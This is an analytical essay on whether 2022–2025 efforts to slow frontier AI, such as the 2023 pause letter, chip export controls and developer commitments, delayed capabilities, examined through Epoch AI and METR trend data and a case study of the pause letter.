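# Did efforts to slow frontier AI from 2022 to 2025 buy any time?

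## What buying time means and what was tried

Buying time means making a given level of AI capability arrive later than it otherwise would have. Most people who want this fear that AI could cause a catastrophe, up to human extinction, and want more months or years for safety research and for governments to prepare. Between 2022 and 2025, safety advocates inside and outside AI companies tried to slow frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given date) or backed measures that might slow it. They published an open letter calling for a pause, and they pressed developers to coordinate with one another and to promise to stop if safeguards fell behind. Some also supported US limits on selling advanced chips to China. It is unclear whether any of this delayed frontier AI, by how much, or even what the right comparison is.

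The question bears on decisions that companies and governments now face. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, including the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support an international effort to build tools for slowing automated AI development. *Pacing the Frontier* says that industry, government and society "may need the option to buy time", but that competition discourages each company and country from slowing down alone. The same month, the nonprofit AI Futures Project proposed delaying superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, until 2040, Axios reported in *First look* (2026). Thomas Larsen, who wrote the proposal with five others, had already argued in 2022 for buying time.

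A delay helps only if capability actually arrives later and someone uses the extra time. Joe Carlsmith argues in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* that safety research takes time, and that if developers lack the time at each stage to make the next stage safe, they will eventually build something they cannot control. Handing the research to AI systems helps, but how much time those systems have still matters.

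How much a delay is worth depends on when it comes. Dario Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argues for slowing down now but thinks that the idea "made little sense" in 2023. Amodei, who heads the AI developer Anthropic, points out that the models of that time could not act coherently as agents or deceive anyone to much effect. Studying them to learn about the risks of later models would have been, in his comparison, like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models, he says, would repay an extra year or two of study. If he is right, a pause in 2023 could have worked exactly as planned and still bought little that alignment researchers could use. (Alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend.)

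### Kinds of delay

A developer can delay a model's training or its release. In a development delay, it trains the model later than it would have. For example, Avery Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining (the first large stage of training) by at least six weeks. It did so mainly to secure the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) against theft and to improve alignment. In a release delay, the developer finishes the model on time but withholds it from the public for a while, which gives the public some weeks to prepare. Meanwhile, the developer's staff can use the finished model and start on its successor, so the next level of capability may not be delayed at all.

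It also matters whose progress slows. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But that closeness also limits how much one company can slow the frontier by itself. If a rival would have reached the same capability in the same month anyway, the frontier advances on schedule and the cautious company only falls behind.

Much the same applies to countries, though slowing the leader can also slow its followers. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing as controlling when AI above a specified capability level is developed "within a given jurisdiction". The project's researchers argue that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones, which would have weaker American models to copy from and weaker methods to steal. There is much less reason to expect that slowing a follower would slow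 the leader, so a country that holds back a follower may leave the frontier where it was.

Some measures slow the leader and let everyone else catch up. The essay series *Slowing AI* gives the example of a temporary ban on training runs above 10^25 operations. Trailing developers, who are not yet near the limit, could continue until they reached it. By contrast, more expensive computing power would slow all developers by roughly similar amounts.

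All of these are gross delays, counted before any side effects. Net delay is the time that slowing efforts gain, minus the time lost through their side effects and through safety advocates' own contributions to AI progress. Those contributions are included because some safety advocates build frontier models themselves. Amodei defends Anthropic's strategy of leading by example in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), but grants that "being ahead also accelerates the field".

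An invented example shows how far gross and net delay can part. Suppose that a leading developer would have finished training a model of a certain capability in month 12. Safety advocates persuade it to slow down, and it finishes in month 15, a gross delay of three months. Meanwhile chips and methods have piled up unused (an overhang, in the jargon), and rivals who draw on them reach the same capability in month 14. Suppose also that the campaign, by telling everyone how powerful AI was about to become, drew in a competitor that would otherwise have stayed out, and that this competitor's work brings the date forward by one more month. The capability arrives in month 13:

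3 months gained − 1 month recovered through overhang − 1 month from the new competitor = 1 month of net delay.

Had the new competitor been worth three months, the answer would have been minus one, and the campaign would have sped AI up.

In this example, only month 13 is recorded as history, while month 12, the date without the effort, has to be estimated. Someone who checked only the first developer's schedule would credit the campaign with three months.

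### The case made in late 2022

In 2022 most people working to prevent an AI catastrophe through technical research worked on alignment directly. Larsen, Wasil and Jimenez challenged that allocation on 5 November in *Instead of technical research, more people should focus on buying time* (2022). They estimated that about a fifth of alignment researchers were trying to buy time, and wanted roughly half to do so. Their main argument was that delaying advanced AI by a year would give every alignment researcher another year, including the best few, who they thought might be worth more than 50 to 100 median researchers. They most valued "end time", the period just before the critical systems arrive, when the field is largest and AI assistants might make a year of research five to ten times as valuable. The means they proposed were mild, such as talks with developers' staff, papers that made the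 risks concrete, and tests to reveal when a model was dangerous. A commenter called Linch guessed that 300 people worked on alignment and 30,000 on advancing AI, so a researcher would need to be about 100 times better at buying time than at safety research for the switch to be worthwhile. That calculation assumes that influence over the pace of AI depends on headcount, which seems doubtful when a single company policy can redirect hundreds of people. Oliver Habryka's objection is harder to dismiss. He thought that warning people about powerful AI mostly makes them want to help build it, so many of these efforts would bring it sooner. The new competitor in the example above illustrates this concern.

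Seven weeks later, Katja Grace's *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022) disputed the reasons people gave for not trying. She argued that restraint over technology is common. US regulators barred human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, for example, and hardly anyone pursues human cloning. Many of her readers thought of AI as an arms race in which each side must build whatever the other does, and she responded with a simple two-player game. A player who builds loses 1 point. If either player builds, there is a 50% chance that both lose 10 points; otherwise, a lone builder takes 10 from the other. Against a builder, a player expects −6 from building and −10 from abstaining. Against an abstainer, a player expects −1 from building and 0 from abstaining. Each player therefore does best by copying the other, which leaves room for coordination, though Grace stressed that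 she had made the numbers up. She acknowledged that huge efforts might buy only a couple of years, but thought even that could be worth having because geopolitics and public opinion, as well as research, can change in a year. Amodei's complaint about 2023 has less force against this part of her case. The measures she listed included precautions agreed between developers, such as pauses, and limits on the computing power used to train and run AI models. She tentatively concluded that people should attempt such measures soon.

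### The four efforts

One of the four efforts was already a month old when Larsen and colleagues wrote. In order of date:

- 7 October 2022, chip export controls. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, in *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), announced rules restricting what companies could sell to China in the way of high-end chips and the equipment to make them.
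- 22 March 2023, the pause letter. The signatories of the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months.
- September 2023, conditional-pause commitments. Anthropic issued its Responsible Scaling Policy, in which it required itself to stop training or deploying a model that passed a danger threshold before set safeguards were ready.
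- May 2024, agreements between developers. At a summit in Seoul, sixteen AI companies jointly pledged to set risk thresholds and to hold back any model whose risks they could not keep below them.

Safety advocates started the pause letter. Its organiser is a nonprofit that works to reduce catastrophic and existential risks (Daily Maverick, *Pause giant AI experiments, Musk and other experts urge*, 2023). Safety advocates were also behind the conditional-pause commitments, this time partly from inside a frontier company. In 2022, Larsen and colleagues had recommended a related project, led by Beth Barnes, to develop tests for dangerous models, in the hope that a worrying result would lead a developer to delay. That project grew into METR, now a leading independent evaluator of AI models.

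The agreements between developers had more mixed origins. Safety advocates had asked for something similar. *Ways to buy time*, the sequel to the November 2022 post, recommended that other developers copy a clause in OpenAI's charter, under which OpenAI would stop competing with another project close to human-level general AI and assist it instead. But the governments of Britain and South Korea convened the Seoul summit, and the companies had their own reasons to sign.

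Export controls were a government measure from the start, and safety advocates only supported them. According to the law firm Arnold & Porter (2022), officials explained the rules by saying the United States should "maintain as large of a lead as possible" in key technologies. A larger lead delays frontier AI only if the leader slows down and uses its margin over rivals for safety work, which Carlsmith calls "burning a lead". If export controls succeeded, that would be some evidence that limits on compute can slow a country down, but little evidence about whether safety advocates can bring such limits about.

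### What the evidence can show

The natural way to look for a delay of the frontier itself is to check trends in model capability. Epoch AI, a research group, combines many benchmarks into a single capability score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of the tasks it completes with a 50% success rate, based on how long they take a skilled human. If one of the four efforts slowed the frontier substantially, progress on such measures should be slower after it than before. But a slowdown could have other causes, and a steady trend would not rule out a delay, because a delay of a few weeks could be too small to distinguish from noise and rising investment could offset a much longer one.

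The records of particular efforts are better suited to finding gross delay. They consist of dated promises, training runs and releases, and sometimes the reasons given by the people in charge. They often show whether a company did anything differently, but usually not what its rivals gained in the meantime.

Comparing the United States with China comes closest to an experiment, because the export controls affected Chinese developers and largely spared American ones. The lag is the number of months between one group reaching a capability level and the other matching it. Because the two countries differ in much besides their supply of chips, the lag alone does not measure the effect of the controls. Measuring that effect also requires an estimate of how the lag would have changed without them.

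Counterfactual estimates are the only kind of evidence that can give a figure for net delay, because only they are meant to account for both when an advance would have come without efforts to slow AI and how much safety advocates themselves added to AI progress. They also depend most on the judgement of whoever makes them, especially about how soon someone else would have made the same advance.

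## Trend data: did frontier AI slow down?

Frontier AI sped up between 2022 and 2025 on the two main measures of capability, most likely during 2024. The one slow period was the year after OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, when no developer released a clearly better model. The pause letter also came out that March, but the data are too coarse to show whether anyone's restraint contributed to the slowdown.

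### How the two measures work

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks on which researchers score AI models. Each one is useful only briefly, because weak models all score near 0% and strong ones all score near 100%. To follow progress for longer, Epoch AI stitches about 40 benchmarks together into the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). It assumes that every model has a single capability C, and that every benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope a, which sets how quickly scores rise with capability. A model's expected score is then

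score = σ(a × (C − D)),

where σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. With a slope of 1, a model one unit below the difficulty scores 27%, and a model two units above it scores 88%. A computer searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce all the known scores together. Two models that never took the same test can still be compared, as long as other models link the tests they did take.

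The units are arbitrary. By convention, Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Anthropic, June 2024) has 130 points and GPT-5 (OpenAI, August 2025) has 150, so twenty points is the distance between these two models, which were released about fourteen months apart.

The time horizon has more natural units. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, timed people with relevant expertise on a set of tasks and gave the same tasks to AI models. For each model, they fitted a logistic curve to its success rate against the logarithm of the human time. The horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the horizon measures how hard a task the model can manage, so a two-hour horizon does not mean that the model can work alone for two hours. The human times are probably too long, because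 the people METR timed knew less about the task than someone doing similar work in their own job. The times for long tasks are the least certain. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) uses 228 tasks, 31 of which take people eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only five of those 31.

Researchers find a trend by plotting each record-setting model against its release date and fitting a line. For time horizons they plot the logarithm, so a straight line means a constant doubling time. A break is a date at which the slope changes. If all developers paused for six months, the plot would go flat for six months and then continue parallel to the old line. Scarcer chips would more likely make the line shallower for as long as the scarcity lasted. A constraint that was already slowing developers when the data begin would produce no break. Because the plots use release dates, a model that a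 developer finished on time but held back looks the same as one it trained late.

### The acceleration of 2024

Epoch AI analyzed 149 models from December 2021 to December 2025, kept the 17 that set a new ECI record, and fitted two straight lines that meet at a single date. The best fit put that date at 8 April 2024. The record rose by 8.3 points a year before then and by 15.5 points a year afterward, which Epoch AI describes as a 90% acceleration. Using the same approach on time horizons, it found a 40% acceleration in October 2024.

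Some acceleration is fairly certain. When the researchers resampled their data many times, the 90% interval for the speed-up ran from 1.3 to 3.1 times. The date is less certain, with an interval from 17 March 2023, five days before the pause letter, to 19 August 2024. On this fit, the faster pace could have begun at about the time of the letter or more than a year later.

Fitting two lines that meet at one date also assumes a particular shape for the trend. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compares eight shapes, from a single straight line to a hyperbola that goes to infinity at a finite date. It applies them to the ECI, time horizons, a combined mathematics index, and an index based on the coding benchmark WeirdML. The researchers fitted each curve only to earlier models, then checked how well it predicted the results of models from the next six months.

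Progress had sped up on three of the four measures. Two separate trend lines fitted those three best, one for ordinary models and one for reasoning models, which developers train to write out long chains of working before they answer. OpenAI released the first reasoning model in September 2024. Progress had not sped up on the fourth measure, WeirdML. This may be because WeirdML gives models only five attempts at each problem and no outside tools, and developers had not been training them for those conditions. The researchers also had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so they could easily have missed a change in the trend.

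In a September 2026 update, Epoch AI estimated that non-reasoning models improved by 6 points a year and reasoning models by 14. The reasoning trend line also starts higher, at 137.3 in mid-September 2024, when the non-reasoning line stood at 132.6. That 4.7-point gap equals about nine months of progress at the non-reasoning pace.

Time horizons doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. On the revised tasks, METR found a doubling time of 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. Part of the speed-up comes from the change of tasks, since the old set gave 165 and 109 days for the same periods. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports a doubling time of about 3.6 months by November 2026, measured on new and harder tasks. The best public models could then manage tasks of up to 27 hours, compared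 with about an hour in March 2025. There is little reason to suspect a slowdown from the slight increase over 89 days, because the tasks and period are different.

### Compute and spending

Developers were meanwhile putting far more computing power into their largest training runs. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 3.1 × 10^23 operations to train GPT-3 in 2020 and 2.1 × 10^25 to train GPT-4, and that xAI used about 5 × 10^26 for Grok 4, released in July 2025. Training compute therefore grew by a factor of about 4.5 a year from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and about 4 a year from GPT-4 to Grok 4. These rates depend heavily on which models are compared. GPT-5 came out a month after Grok 4 and probably took only about three times as much compute as GPT-4.

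Developers rarely publish training costs, but Amodei wrote that Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. Epoch AI used this to estimate its training compute at 2.7 × 10^25 operations. Grok 4 took nearly 19 times as much. At the same price per operation, it would have cost several hundred million dollars, but the real figure may be lower because computing tends to get cheaper.

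Growth this fast could have hidden a sizeable delay, though compute also seems to have stopped growing for a while. Of the models in this data set with an Epoch AI compute estimate, none released before 2025 used even twice as much as GPT-4. But several of those estimates, including the one for Claude 3 Opus, are inferred from benchmark scores. A model that scored no better than GPT-4 would get a similar compute estimate, so these inferred figures are not independent evidence that developers held back.

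### The flat stretch after GPT-4

If restraint delayed the frontier noticeably, the delay should show up in the year after GPT-4. The table gives the score each later model would have needed to keep up, calculated by adding 8 points a year, roughly the pace before the break, to GPT-4's score. The scores and their intervals are from Epoch AI.

| Model | Release date | ECI score (interval) | Score needed to keep up | Shortfall in points | Shortfall in months |
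|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 14 March 2023 | 125.8 (114.6 to 132.7) | 125.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 29 February 2024 | 126.6 (118.3 to 131.0) | 133.5 | 6.9 | 10 |
| GPT-4o | 13 May 2024 | 128.3 (117.9 to 130.6) | 135.1 | 6.8 | 10 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20 June 2024 | 130.0 (fixed) | 136.0 | 6.0 | 9 |
| o1 | 17 December 2024 | 142.3 (139.9 to 143.8) | 139.9 | none | none |

Claude 3 Opus came out 352 days after GPT-4. At 8 points a year, the record should have risen by 7.7 points in that time, but it rose by 0.8. The 6.9-point shortfall equals a little over ten months of progress at that rate. By the end of 2024, OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model, had put the record back above the trend line. So even if something had delayed frontier AI by ten months, the frontier had caught up within 21 months of GPT-4's release.

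Time horizons also barely rose, from 5.4 minutes for GPT-4 to 6.4 for Claude 3 Opus. With a doubling time of 196 days (METR's exact figure for the seven-month trend), Claude 3 Opus was again about ten months late. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then reached 18.7 minutes and was less than four months late, compared with nine on the ECI. This recovery probably overstates the gain in ability. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-estimates the horizons without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans. It finds that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI models. In that range a small gain in ability lengthens the horizon a lot, so tripling it in the spring of 2024 took comparatively little improvement. By the same reasoning, a horizon that hardly moved for a year suggests that ability hardly moved either.

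All this makes a lull in released models likely, but it is much weaker evidence of a delay, because GPT-4 may have arrived early. In the September 2026 fit for non-reasoning models, Epoch AI gives GPT-4 a revised score of 126.2, about 3 points above the trend line for its date. At 6 points a year, that is about half a year early. Claude 3 Opus is 2.7 points below the same line, or about five months late. On this reading, roughly half of the apparent delay came from GPT-4 being early, and only the other half from later models being late. However, the trend line was fitted to data that include the lull, so some of the lull is built into the trend.

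Long gaps between records were also common at the time. GPT-3.5, from March 2022, held the record for a year until GPT-4 beat it. With so few record-setting models, one developer's release schedule can produce a year without a new record even if nothing slowed the field. Whether the lull had anything to do with the pause letter depends on what developers were doing in those months.

The data points themselves are also subject to revision. Epoch AI's earlier data date a Gemini 1.5 Pro with 132.3 points to May 2024, which would have ended the lull a month sooner. The newer data list the May version at 127.2 points and a September 2024 version at 132.7, so the earlier entry was probably a later model with the wrong date. That entry may also have shifted the estimated break in the trend towards the spring.

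It is possible that the pause letter worked, but the case for this rests on the least reliable data in the set. The two-line fit allows only one break, so it averages the lull together with whatever came before. The record rose from 109.0 points in December 2021 to 125.8 in March 2023, or about 13 points a year, which is close to the pace after 2024. Progress could therefore have been fast, lost a year and then resumed, without ever accelerating. But more than half of the early rise is a single jump to GPT-3.5, and from there to GPT-4 the record rose by only 7 points in a year. The starting point is also very uncertain. Google's GLaM, which held the record in December 2021, has an interval from 89 to 116, and Epoch AI itself advises caution with scores from before 2023.

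### How large a delay would show?

At 8 points a year, a six-month delay lowers the record by about 4 points. The interval for GPT-4's score extends 11 points below the central estimate and 7 above it. The revised interval, 120.8 to 130.1, is much narrower but still extends about 5 points below and 4 above. The effect of a six-month delay is therefore no bigger than the uncertainty in the score at which the flat stretch began. The errors may partly cancel between two models tested on many of the same benchmarks, so the gap between GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus could be better known than either score, though it is hard to be sure by how much.

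Another way to estimate the limit is to calculate how late a single model would have to be to fall below the expected range. Epoch AI draws a band around each trend line that should contain the next record-setting model 90% of the time. In September 2023 the bottom of the band was 6 points below the line, or about eleven months of progress at that time's pace. By August 2025 it was 2.7 points below, or a little over two months of progress, because the pace was faster. An unexpected delay of three months might therefore have been visible in 2025, but in 2023, when developers received the pause letter and Anthropic made its first conditional-pause commitment, a delay had to be close to a year.

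In simulations, Epoch AI could reliably detect a sudden and lasting doubling of the pace within two to three months. A plausible slowdown would be smaller and might not last. If the pace had halved for six months in 2025, the frontier would have fallen less than 4 points, or about three months, behind its trend and then continued at its usual rate. None of these methods can detect a delay that affects every model from the start, because the researchers fit the trend line to the delayed models.

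### Is the acceleration real?

The most thorough criticism, Lewis's *General capability* (2026), argues that AI capability has "no good y-axis". In his view, a benchmark can show that one model is better than another, but not how much better. The distances on the ECI come from the logistic curve that Epoch AI chose, and other curves could fit the scores just as well. Lewis compares this with IQ, where the step from 85 to 100 equals the step from 130 to 145 only because psychologists defined it that way. He accepts that a different curve would not change the broad shape of the ECI trend.

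His more damaging point is that the mix of benchmarks changed in 2024. Researchers published many new ones from that year on, mostly in mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, where reasoning models are strong. On average, scores on the new tests rise about 1.5 times as steeply with capability as scores on the old ones. The apparent acceleration might therefore come partly from a change in what the tests measure.

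Lewis suspects that time horizons have a similar flaw. METR's tasks include a group of very short, single-step tasks and a group of longer ones in which a model must get many steps right in a row. Small improvements in accuracy per step greatly increase success on the longer tasks. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time completes a ten-step task 35% of the time, and at 95% per step it completes 60%. Growth speeds up at about the point where models had mastered the short tasks and moved on to the long ones. If Lewis is right, the ECI and time horizons do not confirm each other, because both join different kinds of tests at about the same point. The steady trend on WeirdML, a single benchmark without such a join, fits his account, though he calls the evidence for it "far from conclusive".

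There are partial answers. The result of Epoch AI's comparison of curves held across four ways of choosing which models to count. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) varied how the analysis treats uncertain human times. The doubling time never moved by more than 10%, although individual horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time could still be wrong because of biases this check doesn't cover, for example if METR's more skilled testers did the harder tasks. Fithian's reanalysis probably helps the case for acceleration most. He found that going from 30 minutes to 5 hours is much harder than going from 3 minutes to 30, though both are tenfold increases. Models made most of the harder increase in 2025, when the best horizon rose from well under an hour to nearly five hours, so recent growth is more impressive when measured by difficulty than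 the doubling times suggest. None of this rules out an effect of newer benchmarks on the ECI, so it seems reasonable to believe in the acceleration but doubt its exact size.

Lewis's argument also undermines the table above. If a point on the ECI does not always represent the same gain in capability, then a shortfall of "ten months" is not a real quantity. Dates and rankings are safer because they do not depend on the size of a point. No model beat GPT-4's score for about fifty weeks, whereas no record between September 2024 and June 2026 lasted longer than fifteen weeks. Part of this difference may be because developers had started releasing models more often.

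The ECI record for reasoning models rose in a nearly straight line for 21 months, up to June 2026, so reasoning training brought a lasting increase in pace as well as an initial jump. In August 2025 it had looked plausible that the boost would happen only once and soon run out. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) reported that time horizons had doubled about every 135 days that year, compared with 185 in 2024 and 210 historically. He had thought that much faster progress was possible, perhaps an eight-hour horizon by that date, but saw no very large jumps.

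Progress may even have sped up again. Mowshowitz (2026), summarizing METR's findings at Anthropic in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that capabilities have advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the year and a half before, with an interval of 1.3 to 3 times. He adds that the change is clear only if Anthropic's unreleased models are counted. Outsiders cannot check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR's evaluators found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

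The acceleration may also be limited mostly to mathematics and programming. The three measures that sped up concentrate on these fields, where developers can train models intensively because a computer can check the answers. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra have the highest ECI scores, but *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that neither met the standard expected of an employee on actual tasks from Epoch AI's work.

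Efforts to slow AI could have delayed progress even if it accelerated as much and as generally as the ECI suggests. Between April 2024 and December 2025, the record ECI score rose by about 26 points, at 15.5 points a year. If it would have risen at 18 points a year without those efforts, the top of the interval for that period, they delayed the same gain by almost three months. The trend would still show the fastest progress on record.

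## Case record: the 2023 pause letter

The Future of Life Institute dated its pause letter 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4. Frontier capabilities then barely advanced for about a year, but the letter probably deserves very little of the credit. OpenAI had not been training a successor to GPT-4 before the letter appeared, and other developers kept working on their own models. The letter may have done more to make talk of slowing down respectable, though it is hard to trace any particular government decision to it.

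### The letter and its signatories

The Future of Life Institute wanted a public, verifiable six-month pause that included "all key actors". It did not ask anyone to stop AI research in general. If developers could not arrange the pause quickly, the institute wanted governments to impose a moratorium. During the pause, developers and independent experts would write shared safety protocols, strict enough that any system following them would be "safe beyond a reasonable doubt", and outside experts would audit them. The institute also wanted governments to set up dedicated AI regulators, track large pools of computing power, make companies liable for harm and fund safety research.

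The letter did not define "more powerful than GPT-4". Nine days later, the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) suggested using total training compute as a proxy and pausing runs above some threshold. But OpenAI had not disclosed how much compute GPT-4 took, so a rival could not have known for certain whether its own run exceeded GPT-4's, and outsiders could not have checked. The organisers also conceded that the coordination they hoped for would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months", so a pause of the minimum length would have ended before that work was finished.

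The institute's staff wrote the letter after consulting the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the heads of several nonprofits. Other signatories first heard of it when the institute asked them to sign. Fortune (2023) reported that more than 1,100 people had signed at launch, including Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and Emad Mostaque, then head of the AI developer Stability AI. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did not sign.

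The number of people who signed is unclear. The institute's page shows 31,810 signatures, but two MIT students who studied the letter put the number at over 50,000 within two months. Pranksters added false names in the first days, and the institute may have removed many entries since.

### What the signatories expected

For *Why They're Worried*, a paper for an MIT course, the same two students asked early signatories why they had signed (Struckman and Kupiec, 2023). Their pool was the first hundred signatories with public email addresses, plus nearly every early signatory from MIT. They sent 143 emails, received 37 contributions and spoke to 21 signatories in person. People without time for an interview could fill in a form, which asked separately whether a moratorium was necessary and whether it would happen.

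Almost none of these signatories had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed. Alessandro Perilli, a former technology executive, doubted that anybody who signed had expected one. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line" of the letter. Ricardo Baeza-Yates, who directs research at an AI institute, thought both the request and the reasons for it were wrong. But they shared a belief that AI was moving too fast, and they signed to make developers more careful, prompt regulators to act or alert the public.

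This is a small and skewed sample. About three quarters of the people contacted did not contribute, and MIT was deliberately oversampled. Most of the interviews were held in late April and early May, when it was already fairly clear that nobody was pausing, and people who had once hoped for more may have forgotten it. Even so, these signatories had strikingly little faith in the request they had signed, and developers had little reason to fear that the signatories would hold them to it.

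One interviewee, Peter Reiner, a professor of psychiatry at the University of British Columbia, thought the letter was working. He said it gave companies "some cover" for being cautious and believed they had slowed down, though he added that it was impossible to know. Benjamin Kuipers, a computer scientist at the University of Michigan, was more doubtful because no company could trust the others to pause too.

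### What developers did in the next six months

No leading developer announced a pause. The closest any came was a remark by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, by video link at an MIT event on 13 April. An earlier version of the letter had claimed that OpenAI was already training GPT-5. "We are not and won't for some time," Altman said (SiliconANGLE, 2023).

Altman said OpenAI was not training GPT-5 in order to correct an error, not as a concession. He thought the letter lacked "most technical nuance about where we need the pause". He added that OpenAI was doing other things on top of GPT-4 that raised safety issues the letter had left out, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5 is "nowhere close," says OpenAI chief Sam Altman*. In June he said that training had still not begun and that a lot of work had to come first, according to Tech Newsday's *No GPT-5 yet, Altman says* (2023).

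These statements are narrower than they look, because OpenAI decides which of its models to call GPT-5. It could have trained a model somewhat better than GPT-4 under another name, which would have broken the pause the signatories wanted without making Altman's statements false.

Meanwhile, companies kept releasing models and products:

- On 23 March, OpenAI announced plugins that let ChatGPT use other companies' services.
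- On 10 May, Google released PaLM 2 and said that it was training a larger successor, Gemini.
- On 11 July, Anthropic released Claude 2.
- On 18 July, Meta released Llama 2, with weights that anyone could download.
- On 25 September, three days after the six months ended, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would handle images and speech.

Most of this was compatible with the letter, since PaLM 2, Claude 2 and Llama 2 were not more powerful than GPT-4. Gemini, which Google described in public seven weeks after the letter, was the exception. In December, Google reported that the largest version beat GPT-4 on most of the benchmarks it had tried, so Gemini's training run was probably the kind that the signatories wanted stopped.

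Musk's case is odder. A state business filing shows that X.AI Corporation, of which he was a director, was founded on 9 March, about two weeks before the date on the letter, according to eNCA's *Elon Musk forms X.AI artificial intelligence company*. He had also reportedly bought thousands of processors for an AI project at Twitter. When Musk and OpenAI met in court in 2026, OpenAI's lawyer asked why he had not disclosed his plans for the company when he signed. Musk replied that it was "just an open, non-binding letter", according to *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle*. (That account puts the incorporation shortly after the letter, but the filing is better evidence.)

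Musk had warned about AI for years and may have meant what he signed. But a six-month pause on training models more powerful than GPT-4 would not have held back a company that had no model yet, and would have given it time to catch up. By July 2025, his company xAI had trained Grok 4 with roughly 24 times the compute that Epoch AI estimates for GPT-4.

### Why nothing clearly beat GPT-4 for a year

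OpenAI was ahead of everyone in March 2023, so the lull depended largely on its plans. It had finished training GPT-4 by about September 2022, at least six months before the release. If Altman was telling the truth in April, OpenAI then went some seven months without starting on GPT-5, and only the last three weeks came after the letter.

The time it takes to train and release a model also suggests that the letter didn't cause most of the lull. Suppose that OpenAI had secretly planned to start training GPT-5 on the day the letter came out, and that training would have taken three months and preparing the release another six, as it did for GPT-4. The model would then have reached the public in late December 2023. If OpenAI had dropped this plan because of the letter, users would have noticed no difference for the first nine months of the lull, so the letter could explain at most the part after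 that.

Other developers were still catching up to GPT-4, and those training weaker models had nothing to pause. Anthropic passed GPT-4 on the ECI nearly a year after the letter, by less than a point. Even without the letter, the frontier would not have advanced until another developer passed GPT-4 or OpenAI released its next large model.

Other reasons are more likely to explain why that model took so long. OpenAI may never have planned to train it in 2023. At the MIT event, Altman said that the era of "giant, giant models" was ending and that OpenAI would improve its models in other ways, according to BigDATAwire's *Sam Altman Debunks GPT-5 Rumors, Shifts Focus to Improving Existing Models* (2023). OpenAI is unlikely to have reached that view in the three weeks since the open letter. Nearly a year later, long after the six months had ended, he was still saying that OpenAI had "a lot of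 other important things to release first", according to Fortune (2025). A successor to GPT-4 also seems to have been hard to build even when the company was trying. The same Fortune article mentions reports from late 2024 that OpenAI's new model was behind schedule and costing more than expected.

Chips were also scarce. In May 2023, Altman told a US Senate subcommittee that OpenAI would love it if people used its products less, because it did not have enough chips. A chip serving ChatGPT users can't be used for training at the same time. To train a model with ten times GPT-4's compute in the same time, a developer needs ten times as many chips, or a little over three times as many if each is three times as fast. It then has to find buildings and electricity for them, which can easily take a year or more.

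The public record is too thin to divide the lull among these causes. OpenAI and its suppliers hold documents that could do it:

| Possible cause | Records that would test it | What they would show if it mattered |
|---|---|---|
| The pause letter | OpenAI's training schedules from just before and just after 22 March 2023 | A later start for the next large run, with no change in chip supply |
| Earlier plans | Budgets and board papers from late 2022 | No large run planned for 2023 |
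| Scarce chips | Orders and delivery dates at OpenAI, Microsoft and Nvidia | Training starts soon after late deliveries |
| Demand for existing models | The weekly split of chips between users and training | A falling share for training as ChatGPT grew |
| Time to build clusters | Construction and power contracts for data centers | A start date that depends on when a site is finished |

Emails from the weeks after the letter would help too, since a schedule can slip for reasons that nobody enters in it.

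The letter might still have held OpenAI back a little, because it prompted Altman to say publicly that the company would not train GPT-5 "for some time". He would then have found it embarrassing to start in May, even if the chips had arrived early. But there is no sign that OpenAI was ready to start sooner. The letter seems most likely to have caused no delay in development, and a delay of more than a few weeks would be surprising.

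### What the organisers wanted

The organisers do not claim that anyone paused. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, told Albergotti (2023), in *Author of 'pause AI' letter reflects on its impact*, that he was "never expecting there to actually be an immediate pause". He said his main goal had been to legitimise the debate, and that many people were anxious about AI but kept quiet for fear of being branded "Luddite scaremongers". His signs of success were Senate hearings, politicians who now felt comfortable asking about the risks, and a poll in which two thirds of Americans wanted some kind of pause.

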